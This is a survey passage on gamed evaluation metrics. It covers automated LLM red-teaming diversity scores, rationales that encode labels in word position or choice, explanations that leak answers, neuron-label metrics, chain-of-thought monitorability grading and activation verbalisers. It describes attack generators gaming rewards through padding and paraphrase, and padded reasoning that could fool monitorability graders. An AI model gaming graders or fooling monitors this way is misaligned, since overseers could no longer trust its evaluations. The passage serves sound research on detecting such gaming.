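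### Success as a threshold

Another way to combine the two aims is to maximise variety while requiring only a set level of success. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) do this in *DiveR-CT*, pointing out that a developer has little reason to prefer a reply with a harm score of 0.96 to one with 0.83. Their generator must reach a chosen average harm score, and fluency is a second condition. Training raises the weight on a condition while the generator violates it and lowers the weight once the generator meets it.

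This gave precise control, with thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 producing attack success rates of 49%, 69% and 87%. But the conditions apply to averages, so a threshold of 0.7 would allow three prompts in ten to fail completely if the rest scored 1. Some of those failed prompts could still be random text unless the fluency condition excluded it. Zhao and colleagues measure diversity only among successful attacks, so such failures don't count towards their diversity results.

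They also found a fault in the curiosity-driven novelty reward that is almost the reverse of padding. That reward compares a new prompt with the whole history, so one strange prompt can earn it repeatedly. Suppose the history holds 10,000 prompts, all at distance 1 from an outlier, so that the outlier's average distance from the history is 1. After the generator has written the outlier 100 times, the average distance for the 101st copy is still 10,000/10,100, or about 0.99.

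Comparing each prompt only with its 16 nearest neighbours in the history fixes the problem. Once the history contains 16 copies of a prompt, all the nearest neighbours of another copy are identical to it, so its distance is zero. Going back to the whole history gave a higher average distance between successful attacks (0.41 against 0.39) but lower scores on the other three diversity measures, so a developer who looked only at average distance would have chosen the worse version.

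Zhao and colleagues also had a second classifier, which played no part in training, grade the same attacks. The success of plain reinforcement learning fell sharply under this classifier, while DiveR-CT kept more of its success than the other methods at comparable training scores. A second classifier can expose a quirk of the first, but not a mistake that both make.

DiveR-CT also ran a check that is closer to the purpose of red-teaming. It trained the target on each method's successful attacks, paired with refusals, and then tested it on outside collections of attacks. Training on DiveR-CT's prompts made the target more resistant than training on the curiosity-driven ones, which worked better than prompts from plain reinforcement learning. Copies and padding should do little to improve this result, because they teach the target nothing new.

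### Whether newer measures resist padding and paraphrase

The main diversity score in *PersonaTeaming* (2026) still relies on word overlap. It is 1 minus Self-BLEU, so it rises as prompts share fewer words. Random padding raises it, and so does replacing each word with a synonym.

Embedding distance should recognise paraphrases better, but length affects it in ways that are hard to predict. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) trained an attacker on success alone in three runs and compared the attacks it wrote for the same harmful request. By the end of training, the average distance between these attacks had fallen by 37% to 39%, while first-attempt success had risen from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

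The attacks had also grown longer, and longer attacks were more similar to each other even before training. Padding had the opposite effect in OpenAI's study, but the two findings are compatible because arbitrary text makes two attacks differ, whereas longer ordinary attacks may have more in common. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the loss of diversity shrank to between 28% and 32%. Matching for length removes part of this distortion, but random words could still make two equally long attacks look different.

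In two of Tava's runs, diversity rose to 1.4 and 1.7 times its starting level before it fell, so an early check would have missed the decline. Continuing to train the target against the attacks only delays the narrowing, according to *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026).

Tava found that only 13% to 21% of pairs had a similarity above 0.95 at the end of training. This doesn't show that the prompts stayed varied, because paraphrases of one template can fall below that cutoff, and no person checked how many templates there were. When the successful attacks were automatically sorted into seven broad strategies, the share of one strategy rose from 14% early in training to 63% late, which suggests strong narrowing. The sorting used the same embedding model as the distances, so it isn't independent evidence.

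Topic is another source of error. *CoFiBreak* (2026) confirms that the harmful intent behind a prompt distorts embedding distance, the problem OpenAI's topic removal was meant to solve. Its reward combines coverage of a list of strategies with a measure of content that doesn't depend on intent. The resulting attacker found 1.6 to 2 times as many successful detailed strategies as the strongest alternative. However, the list is fixed, so the coverage measure doesn't count strategies that aren't on it.

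Other researchers count categories instead of measuring distance. In *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025) sort attacks into a grid of 14 kinds of harm and 11 styles, which gives 154 cells. Each cell keeps the attack with the highest harm score. *Coverage* is the share of cells that contain an attack, and the *quality-diversity score* is the sum of the harm scores over all cells. The training reward is the product of the harm score, the probability that the reply belongs to the requested kind of harm, and the probability that the prompt has the requested style.

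A hundred paraphrases in one cell count once, and padding a prompt doesn't raise coverage unless it changes a label. This is a clear improvement on distance. Empty outputs can still raise coverage, because a prompt can fill a cell even if its harm score is close to zero. On one target, a generator with only supervised training covered 83% of the cells and had a quality-diversity score (the sum of harm scores) of 66, while one trained with reinforcement learning covered 75% and scored 77. The quality-diversity score is therefore safer to report than coverage alone. Some of the 11 styles also differ mainly in wording, so rewriting one request in each of them could fill several cells.

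The labels come from language models, which a generator might learn to fool. To check for this, Wang and colleagues had a model that was not used in training relabel the styles. Their method's scores on three targets fell by 2% to 10% but were still higher than those of the alternatives. They kept the original harm scores, so the check did not test the harm grader.

The choice of measure can reverse the verdict on a method. Rainbow Teaming, an earlier method that searches a similar grid, covered between 40% and 66% of the cells in Wang and colleagues' tests. *OpenRT* (2026), a comparison of many attack methods, gives it a diversity score below 0.001 and describes its prompts as virtually identical across different requests, though the implementations may differ. *OpenRT* also found that success and diversity often diverge. One method succeeded 97.5% of the time against GPT-5.2 with a diversity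 score of only 0.17.

*ASPIRE* (2026) counts only confirmed failures and sorts them by consequence, method of attack and where the attack entered the system. Its two measures are the probability that two randomly chosen failures belong to different categories, and entropy, which is highest when the failures are spread evenly over all categories. Random text adds nothing because it produces no confirmed failures, while paraphrases of one attack fall into a single category and tend to lower both measures. Both measures depend only on how the failures are distributed, so ten failures spread evenly over ten categories score the same as a thousand spread the same way. A report therefore has to give the number of distinct failures as well.

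All of these counts depend on what "confirmed" means. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the number of unique failures found per unit of time, tests whether each can be triggered again, and has experts check a sample for false alarms. Repeating a test wouldn't expose a grader that makes the same mistake every time, but the experts could, and they would probably have rejected the reply about becoming a doctor as a false alarm.

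## Rationales that give away the answer without explaining it

Suppose a model reads a beer review and predicts that the reviewer liked how the beer looked. A *rationale* is what we offer as the reason for that prediction, either a few words from the review or a short text written for the purpose. Nobody can look up the true reason, so researchers often score a rationale by how well it lets someone else recover the prediction. The easiest way to score well is to reveal the prediction without explaining it.

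### Selecting words from the input

A common design uses two neural networks. A *selector* reads the whole text and keeps a few words, and a *predictor* tries to recover the label from those words alone. Developers train the two together to make the predictor accurate. If the predictor gets the label right from only "huge tan head", those words are presumably the reason for the label.

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, write the usual requirements for a rationale as two conditions. X is the text, Y is the label, R is the selected words, and Zᵢ is 1 if the selector keeps word i and 0 otherwise.

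- Sufficiency: P(Y | R) = P(Y | X)
- Compactness: Σ Zᵢ ≤ s and Σ |Zᵢ − Zᵢ₋₁| ≤ c

Sufficiency means the selected words predict the label as well as the full text does. Compactness limits how many words the selector keeps and how scattered they are. Without that limit, the selector could keep the entire text, which would be sufficient but wouldn't explain anything.

The two conditions together still allow a vacuous solution, in which the selector keeps the first word when the label is 0 and the last word when it is 1:

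| Review | Label | Word kept | Words left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour is awful here | 0 | The | colour is awful here |
| The colour is lovely here | 1 | here | The colour is lovely |

The predictor only has to check which position is filled. It is always right, and the rationale is a single word, so both conditions are fully met. But the selector has classified the review itself and encoded the answer in the position of that word. Yu and colleagues call this *degeneration*.

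The words left over expose the code, because they still include "awful" and "lovely". Yu and colleagues therefore add a third condition, comprehensiveness:

H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h.

Rᶜ is the leftover text, H is the remaining uncertainty about the label, and h is a chosen margin. Under the code, both uncertainties are 0 bits, so the condition fails for any positive margin. If the selector keeps "awful" and "lovely" instead, both reviews have the same leftover text. If the labels are equally common, that text leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the label, and the condition holds for any margin up to 1 bit.

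Training enforces this with a third network, which learns to predict the label from the leftovers. The selector's penalty is max(L_p − L_c + h, 0), where L_p is the predictor's loss and L_c is the third network's loss. With h = 1, the penalty is 1 for the code and 0 for the sensible selection. Moving the code to other positions doesn't lower the penalty, because the third network can infer the position from the gap in the leftovers.

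Yu and colleagues tested this on reviews of a beer's appearance, where a classifier that read the full text was 87.1% accurate. One selector first predicted the label and then chose about eight words to match, which makes it easier for the chosen words to become a code for the label. A predictor that read only those words was 87.0% accurate, but a separate network was 85.8% accurate using only the remaining words. After removing words at random instead, accuracy on the remaining text was only 83.1%, so the selector's words contained less of the evidence than a random selection did.

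Adding the penalty cut the leftover accuracy to 73.6%, but also lowered the predictor's accuracy by 1.7 points. The drop in leftover accuracy is a clear improvement, though the figure would be 51.3% with no words left over. Reviewers probably repeat themselves too much for an eight-word rationale to cover everything.

A code can use word choice instead of position. In another test, a selector trained without the penalty mostly picked colour words, which appear in most reviews of a beer's appearance. Yu and colleagues suspect that the networks used some colours to signal a positive label and others to signal a negative one. The predictor was right 76.4% of the time, compared with 80.4% with the penalty and 82.3% with the full text. This loss of accuracy is better evidence of a code than the colour words themselves, because colour could be a real reason to like a beer's looks.

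### A digit recognised from one pixel

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found a more extreme case in L2X, an existing method for selecting important features. Given images of handwritten digits, L2X kept one pixel out of 784, and its predictor identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. One pixel contains very little information about a digit, but the choice of which pixel to keep can easily signal one of ten answers.

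They also proved that the score rewards this. If the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than features, and the score penalises each extra feature, then the best solution keeps at most one feature.

Their check, EVAL-X, trains a separate predictor on images in which a coin toss decides whether to keep each pixel. The coin tosses don't depend on the image, so the pattern of kept pixels carries no information about the digit and this predictor can't learn a code. It then tries to name digits from each method's selected pixels:

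| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. An earlier check, ROAR, trains a new predictor on the selected pixels. That doesn't work here because the new predictor can learn the code just as the old one did.

Jethani and colleagues propose REAL-X as a fix. It trains its predictor on randomly masked inputs, as EVAL-X does, and the selector has to work with that predictor, so its high score in the last column partly follows from its design. In a more independent test, two radiologists ranked four methods by whether the parts each method selected from 50 chest X-rays were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method had 2.29.

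EVAL-X could underrate a legitimate selection that is very small. Its predictor is trained on images with random masks that keep about half the pixels, so almost none of its training images are nearly empty.

A selector can also omit a feature that matters and encode its value in the choice of other features. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain, where a blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, determines which other evidence matters. A selector could pass on the heart scan when troponin is abnormal and the chest X-ray when it is normal. The predictor can infer the blood result from which image it receives, so the rationale never includes troponin even though it affects every prediction. In three artificial datasets with this kind of deciding feature, L2X and INVASE selected it between 24% and 62% of the time, while REAL-X always did.

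### When selecting nothing scores well

An empty rationale can score highly on some sufficiency measures. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton, Rathore and Tan, 2020) defines sufficiency as 1 minus the fall in the model's confidence when the model is given only the rationale. In one of the paper's examples, a model that detects personal attacks classifies a harmless Wikipedia comment. The rationale is empty but scores 0.971, because the model predicts "no attack" even when given no text.

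Their repair rescales the score so that an empty rationale gets zero:

(S(R) − S(∅)) / (1 − S(∅)).

For that comment, a rationale with a raw score of 0.98 would now get 0.31. But if the model is as confident with no text as with all of it, S(∅) is 1 and the formula divides by zero, so the score can't be used to evaluate any rationale.

### Pretrained language models made degeneration worse

Most early work on selecting words used small networks that read a text one word after another, such as the GRU. In *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, Yuan, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that pretrained language models like BERT selected worse rationales than a GRU, although they have already learned from large amounts of text and should do better. They measured agreement with words that people had marked in beer reviews, using the F1 score, which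 combines precision and recall. For four selection methods, F1 was between 45 and 57 with a three-layer GRU and between 32 and 40 with BERT.

They also counted a case as an outright failure if the predictor was right even though the rationale contained at most a fifth of the words people had marked and at least 30% of it was punctuation, articles and similar filler. With BERT, this happened in 48% of test reviews.

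Yuan and colleagues trace this to how BERT represents words. Each layer mixes information from the rest of the sentence into every word's vector. By the last layer, the vectors within a sentence were much more alike, making it harder for the selector to distinguish an important phrase from a comma. BERT also picked up more misleading correlations. A beer that looks good often smells good too, so words about its smell can predict the rating for its looks.

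The remedy uses the first seven of BERT's twelve layers, where the vectors still differ, as the selector and the last five as the predictor. It discards irrelevant words in two stages and adds a training term that compares predictions from the rationale with predictions from the full text. F1 for words about smell was 64, up from 49 for the best earlier method that used BERT.

Splitting one network into a selector and a predictor may create another way to pass the label in code. If the predictor receives the selected words as vectors from layer seven, those vectors already contain information about the unselected words, so even the vector for a comma could encode the label. The predictor's accuracy can't rule this out. The rationale's agreement with the words people marked is better evidence, but it shows that the rationale looks sensible to a person, which isn't quite the same as showing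 what the model used.

### Explanations that restate the answer

A free-text rationale can state the answer directly, without needing a code. The usual score for such texts is *simulatability*, the share of a model's answers that an observer can predict from the question and the explanation. A rationale that only states the model's answer, such as "The answer is B", therefore gets a perfect score.

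Banning explanations that reveal the answer would exclude most good ones. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that human explanations reveal the answer about 85% of the time for a set of commonsense questions, and 97% of the time when the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Their score, LAS, tries to correct for this *label leakage* without forbidding it.

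A language model plays the observer. For each question x, explanation e and model answer ŷ, the gain is

1[ŷ | x, e] − 1[ŷ | x],

where each term is 1 if the observer predicts ŷ from what follows the bar and 0 if not. An explanation counts as leaking if the observer can predict ŷ from e alone. LAS averages the gain within the leaking group and within the non-leaking group, then takes the mean of the two averages.

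Adjusting for leakage changed the result for one model that answered commonsense questions. The observer predicted 92.3% of the model's answers when given its explanations, and 90.1% when given explanations written by people. But the model's explanations had a leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) score of −1.3 points, compared with 14.7 for the human explanations.

Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) only partly corrects for explanations that give away the answer, because a restatement still gets full credit within the leaking group. Suppose the observer can guess 60 of 100 answers from the questions alone, and 99 of the explanations just state the answer. The average gain in the leaking group is about 0.40. If the one remaining explanation changes nothing, the gain in the non-leaking group is 0. LAS averages the two groups' gains, so it is about 0.20, or 20 points, even though none of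 the explanations explains anything. If all 100 explanations state the answer, the non-leaking group is empty and LAS is undefined.

Human ratings of the explanations might not have revealed the problem. In 902 crowdworker ratings, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. Hase and colleagues also trained models to help the observer while penalising leakage. In one case, leakage fell from 86% to 75%, but only one of four changes in LAS was statistically significant.

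### Counting only new information

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, put the vacuous solution into the score as the baseline. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the baseline b is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They train one model, g′, to predict the answer from b, and another, g, to predict it from b together with the rationale r. The score is

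REV = log g(answer | r, b) − log g′(answer | b).

A rationale that only repeats b should score about zero. In tests by Chen and colleagues, LAS gave such restatements quite high scores and REV gave them low ones. They also scored 250 knowledge-base sentences that contained the right answer but had little to do with the question, such as "Monarchies are countries" for a question about kingdoms. These averaged 0.26, compared with 1.14 for human rationales on the same questions.

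The weak point is that b contains the answer. If g′ already gives the answer a probability of 0.99, even a perfect rationale can add only about 0.01. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) also found that a rationale which just restates the question gets a REV score of 0.436. The scoring models are not given the question separately, so repeating it helps them identify which part of b is the answer. Such a rationale is a null output, since it copies the input, yet human rationales scored only −0.04 and 0.28 on the paper's two sets of questions.

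RORA instead tries to measure what a rationale adds to the question once its leaks are ignored:

RORA = average of log p(answer | question, rationale) − log p(answer | question),

where the first model has learned to disregard leaks. It does so in three steps:

1. A small model learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone, and RORA flags the words it relies on most. Such a weak model can probably use only shortcuts.
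2. Another model rewrites the flagged words to suit each possible answer, so that in some copies of the data the leak points to the wrong one.
3. The scoring model trains on all the copies, with a penalty unless the same predictor works well on every copy.

Deleting the flagged words would be simpler, but the positions of the gaps can also give away the answer, as with the position code. For example, a gap just before the main verb often means that "not" was deleted.

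Jiang and colleagues tested the scores on true-or-false questions such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, using rationales that they knew to be empty:

| Score | Human rationale | Human rationale plus answer | Question and answer as one sentence | Answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection against leaks | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
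| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Only RORA ranks the human rationale above both empty ones, and adding the answer hardly changes its score. Its scores also correlate better with people's ratings of individual rationales (0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV).

The empty sentence still gets more than a third of the human rationale's score. A stronger scoring model reduced that share to 7%, but the result also depends on how readily the first step flags words. A leak that the small model misses could still raise the score if the larger scoring model can use it. These figures come from models much weaker than current ones, so they are mainly of historical interest, but the faults in the formulas don't depend on the models.

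*Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) tested scores on explanations known to be bad before *RORA* did. It used explanations generated from only one of the three inputs that the generator normally receives. An explanation generated from the label alone can't draw on the sentences it is meant to explain, so a good faithfulness metric should score it lower.

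### Long explanations that mention everything

Models now often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers hope to spot problems by reading it. One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to insert a word into the question and, if the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions that word. An explanation that mentions every word in the question always passes this test.

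*The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) argues that an explanation should mention influential words more often than words that made no difference. Its score, the Correlational Counterfactual Test, also accounts for how much each word changed the model's probabilities. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) introduces a simpler version, phi-CCT, that doesn't need the probabilities.

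As a toy example, suppose we insert 100 words, one at a time, and 20 of them change the answer. The last column is the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no quantities:

| Explanations | Influential words mentioned | Other words mentioned | Older test | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention everything | 20 of 20 | 80 of 80 | 100% | undefined |
| Mention all but one irrelevant word | 20 of 20 | 79 of 80 | 100% | 0.05 |
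| Selective | 15 of 20 | 10 of 80 | 75% | 0.58 |
| State only the answer | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 0% | undefined |

The older test ranks the selective explanations below the ones that mention everything, and the correlation reverses that order. When the explanations mention all the words or none, there is no variation to correlate. The software has to treat the correlation as zero in such cases, because dropping them would leave the emptiest explanations untested.

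Siegel and colleagues studied this trade-off between concise and comprehensive explanations across 75 models, including how far the scores can be gamed. They found that larger and more capable models were more faithful on every measure they used. Their second new score, F-AUROC, measures whether a model can produce good explanations at different levels of detail. On the usual scale for such measures, a model that mentioned everything at every level would score 0.5, the same as chance.

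*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) instead uses a language model to grade written reasoning on *legibility*, which is whether a person can follow it, and *coverage*, which is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. Legibility was above 99% for all four models named in the results, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 2.5 Pro's coverage was also above 99%. A second grading model gave similar results, so the high scores were probably not just due to the first grader overrating its own outputs.

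A text that only restates the answer would be perfectly legible, but it should get low coverage on a hard problem as long as the grader doesn't count the stated answer as reasoning. A very long text that clearly worked through every possible approach could score well on both measures, because neither definition penalises irrelevant material. Coverage isn't meant to penalise reasoning that contradicts the final answer either, although the grader flagged some such contradictions. Real reasoning already scores above 99%, so grading some deliberately padded reasoning in the same way would show whether the scores distinguish the two.

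## Text descriptions of neurons and activations

A rationale explains one answer, while other tools describe what happens inside the network. Some give a single neuron a short label, such as "pets". Newer ones take all the numbers that a model computes at one point in a text and turn them into sentences.

### How a neuron gets a label and a score

To label a neuron, a person or a language model looks at the inputs that activate it most and describes what they have in common. The same procedure works for the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a shortcut in which a language model receives the feature itself and completes the phrase "The target concept is:". The model learns to do this from reference labels, so it will probably reproduce their faults.

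Oikarinen and colleagues showed that 19 existing ways of scoring neuron descriptions all compare two lists. One holds the neuron's activation on each input. The other records where the described concept occurs, according to human raters, a labelled dataset or another model. In the simplest version, both lists contain only 0s and 1s, and the neuron counts as active on the inputs with the highest activations.

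One example is a neuron that responds to pets. It is active on the first three of six test pictures, which show a dog, a cat and another dog. The other three show a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Where the concept occurs | Recall | Precision | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 0 1 0 0 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 1 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
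| animal | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is the share of the neuron's active inputs that contain the concept. Precision is the share of inputs containing the concept on which the neuron is active. IoU (intersection over union) is the number of inputs that both contain the concept and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. Recall gives "pet" the same score as "animal", and precision gives it the same score as "dog" or "cat", so only IoU singles out "pet".

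The broadest possible label is "any image", or "any text" for a language model. It has a recall of 1 for every neuron in every network, and we can write it without looking at any of them, so it is an empty output with the maximum score. Precision also has a trivial solution, which is a label that fits only one picture. For example, "this exact photo of a brown dog" has a precision of 1 as long as the neuron is active on that picture.

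Perhaps the most common way to evaluate a neuron's label is to show people the inputs that activate the neuron most and ask whether the label fits. Oikarinen and colleagues showed that this measures only recall, so an honest rater would have to approve the label "any image".

### Deleting and adding concept labels

Oikarinen and colleagues turned the pets example into two tests that alter the correct concept's list. The missing-labels test changes each 1 to 0 with probability one half, imitating a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test changes randomly chosen 0s to 1s until the concept occurs about twice as often, imitating a label that is too broad. A sound metric should give the altered list a lower score than the original.

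The researchers scaled every metric from 0 to 1 and counted the share of neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001. For a metric to pass, this share had to exceed 90% in both tests, on real neurons and on simulated ones that match a concept perfectly. The real neurons came from eight settings, covering image and language models, hidden and final layers, linear probes, and networks built around concepts that people had named in advance.

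Five of the 18 metrics passed: correlation, cosine similarity, AUPRC, F1 and IoU. The table gives the results on real neurons for these five and some of the others.

| Metric | Score fell after deleting half | Score fell after doubling | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
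| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | no |
| Correlation, mainly on top activations | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the two lists agree. AUC is the probability that an active input ranks above an inactive one, and AUPRC summarises how precision changes as recall rises. Recall never fell in the extra-labels test because adding labels can't remove the concept from an input where the neuron is active.

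These tests add labels at random, while real mistakes may depend on meaning. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore repeated the extra-labels test with real broader categories and got essentially identical results.

### Why rare features cause most failures

Suppose a feature is active on 2,000 texts out of a million. The correct label has an accuracy of 1. A label that also marks 2,000 other texts at random still has an accuracy of 0.998 and an AUC of 0.999. A label that fits no text also has an accuracy of 0.998, because the feature is inactive on nearly every text. IoU falls to 0.5 for the label with the extra texts and to 0 for the one that fits nothing, however rare the feature is.

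On neurons active on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra-labels test. But training sparse autoencoders encourages features to activate rarely, so the failing metrics are least reliable on the features researchers now label most often.

Sampling can create the same problem in a metric that is otherwise sound. Judging a million texts is expensive, so developers often use a small sample in which highly activating texts are heavily over-represented. Oikarinen and colleagues simulated this with 25 texts from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. For the feature above, all 25 top texts activate the feature and fit the label. Doubling the number of texts the label matches adds 2,000 false matches elsewhere, but 25 random texts will contain none of them about 95% of the time. When they contain none, the score stays the same, so correlation behaves much like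 recall.

Researchers scored early labels for GPT-2 neurons and for sparse autoencoder features on samples of this kind. Oikarinen and colleagues say this explains why others later found low F1 scores for some GPT-2 labels with very high correlations.

Some evaluations have the opposite bias. They use a generative model to create new inputs that fit the label, such as pictures of dogs, and check whether the neuron responds. They don't test what else activates the neuron, so a label that is too narrow can go unnoticed.

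### Neurons whose function is known

The two tests only show whether a metric responds to damage. In a second evaluation, Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether a metric finds the right label, using neurons whose function is known, such as those in the final layer of a classifier, where each neuron stands for one class. They scored every pairing of a neuron with a candidate label and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the wrong ones, with 1 being a perfect result.

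Correlation scored highest (0.88), followed by cosine similarity (0.87), AUPRC (0.84), and F1 and IoU (both 0.81), which always rank pairs identically. Recall scored 0.67, and correlation on mainly top activations scored 0.66. Precision scored 0.80, close to F1, although it had failed the missing-labels test. This is probably because few of the wrong candidates were narrower versions of the right label, the main kind of error that precision misses.

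Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient. They warn, for example, that cosine similarity is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. Suppose the pet neuron activates at 11 on pets and 10 on the other animals. The cosine similarity is then 0.74 for "pet" but 0.999 for both "animal" and "any image". Cosine similarity presumably passed because few of the tested neurons were like this. Correlation subtracts the average first, so it gives "pet" a score of 1. It is undefined for "any image", because that label has the same value for every image.

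Even a label with a high correlation may describe only something that tends to accompany what the neuron responds to. Šekrst and Geld (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that such a label can fail when the data change, and they make a related argument about tools that describe whole activations.

### Tools that turn activations into sentences

At each point in a text, a language model computes a vector of several thousand numbers, called an activation. An *activation oracle* is a second language model that receives these activations and a question about them. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained theirs on about a million examples of three tasks. The first is to answer questions about the instructions a model received, such as what tone to adopt. The second is to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether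 a review is positive. The third is to predict up to 20 tokens (words or parts of words) that came just before or after the part of the text where the activations were computed.

These tasks need known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method from Anthropic that doesn't. It uses two modified copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* turns an activation h into a text z, and the *reconstructor* turns z back into an activation. Training minimises the average of

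‖h − reconstructor(z)‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward for texts that lead to a small error. Both are first trained on summaries written by Claude. The developers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. This initial training typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and full training raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

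Setting the average to zero matters because activations from the same model have a lot in common. Suppose each activation consists of a shared component of length 3 and an individual component of length 1 at right angles to it. A constant output along the shared component would then have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with every activation. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) avoids this by subtracting the average before computing the cosine. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) instead uses the similarity between reconstructions and the wrong activations as the chance level.

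This rules out the constant, but a text could still score highly while revealing little about the model. It could repeat the input, draw on the verbaliser's own knowledge, or use a code that only the reconstructor can decode.

### Restating the input

The model produces an activation when it processes a text, and the reconstructor starts as a copy of the layers that produced that activation. If the verbaliser repeated the whole text, the reconstructor could process it and recover almost the same activation. The score would be close to the maximum, but a person who already has the text would learn nothing.

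Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss this possibility under the name "input inversion". In their set-up, an explanation can't copy the whole input, because explanations have fewer than 500 tokens and the training texts are longer. They find sentences quoted from the input, but these don't dominate.

A description can get much of its score by quoting a short stretch of the input. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of each text, with no explanation, and it accounted for 0.64 of the variance. The full tool, which took activations from 12 consecutive positions as input, reached about 0.8. Its explanations repeated 11.2 consecutive tokens from the input on average, compared with 2.8 for the standard version. Bazzani and Mossing don't consider this a major problem at present, because the tool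 did about as well as the standard version on most of their other tests.

Tests of these tools can have the same weakness as the training score. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked whether verbalisers report anything that the input text doesn't already provide. They took questions from earlier evaluations, such as which currency a country mentioned in the text uses, and gave the same language model the text and the question but no activations.

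| Method | Accuracy with Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy with Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Verbaliser trained to answer questions | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Untrained verbaliser (Patchscopes) | 0.38 | 0.27 |

The activations gave no advantage on average. Li and colleagues also trained a model to recover the input text from activations and then answered the questions from the recovered text. This method did about as well as the trained verbaliser on most of the tasks. A high score on these questions may therefore show only that activations still contain the input.

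Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all five of their main evaluations. They use the evaluations only to compare versions of their own tool. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) describes a tool that explains activations from several models. The paper reports how closely the tool's answers match reference texts on tasks such as retrieving facts and summarising, but restating the input could also earn much of that score.

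Activation oracles are especially vulnerable to this problem because one of their training tasks is to predict nearby text. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of their apparent successes to paraphrasing text recovered from the activations.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) changed the training questions in response. A language model split another model's written reasoning in two and asked about the second part. Each question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This change alone raised the oracle's score on the paper's benchmark from 0.244 to 0.310, where 0 is chance, and further changes raised it to 0.435. In a separate test, the original oracle had to say why a model was about to change course in its reasoning. With activations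 from the last 50 tokens, it did better than the same language model reading the full text.

Bazzani and Mossing found another case in which descriptions were more useful than the text. They asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to infer a blogger's age, the period in which a book was written or an essayist's native language. For almost all of 32 phrasings of each question, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document, which simple copying can't explain. But the larger Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, so the text contained the clues and Qwen had failed to use them when asked.

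### The verbaliser's own knowledge

A verbaliser is itself a language model, so it can answer a question about the world from memory. To separate its knowledge from the target's, Li and colleagues trained target models on biographies of fictional people and gave them prompts that mentioned a person. The verbaliser had never read the biographies. These are the results for naming a person's country with Llama:

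| Biographies | Text only | Trained verbaliser |
|---|---|---|
| Details fit the person's name | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Same details, shuffled between people | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Invented names and details | 0.00 | 0.00 |

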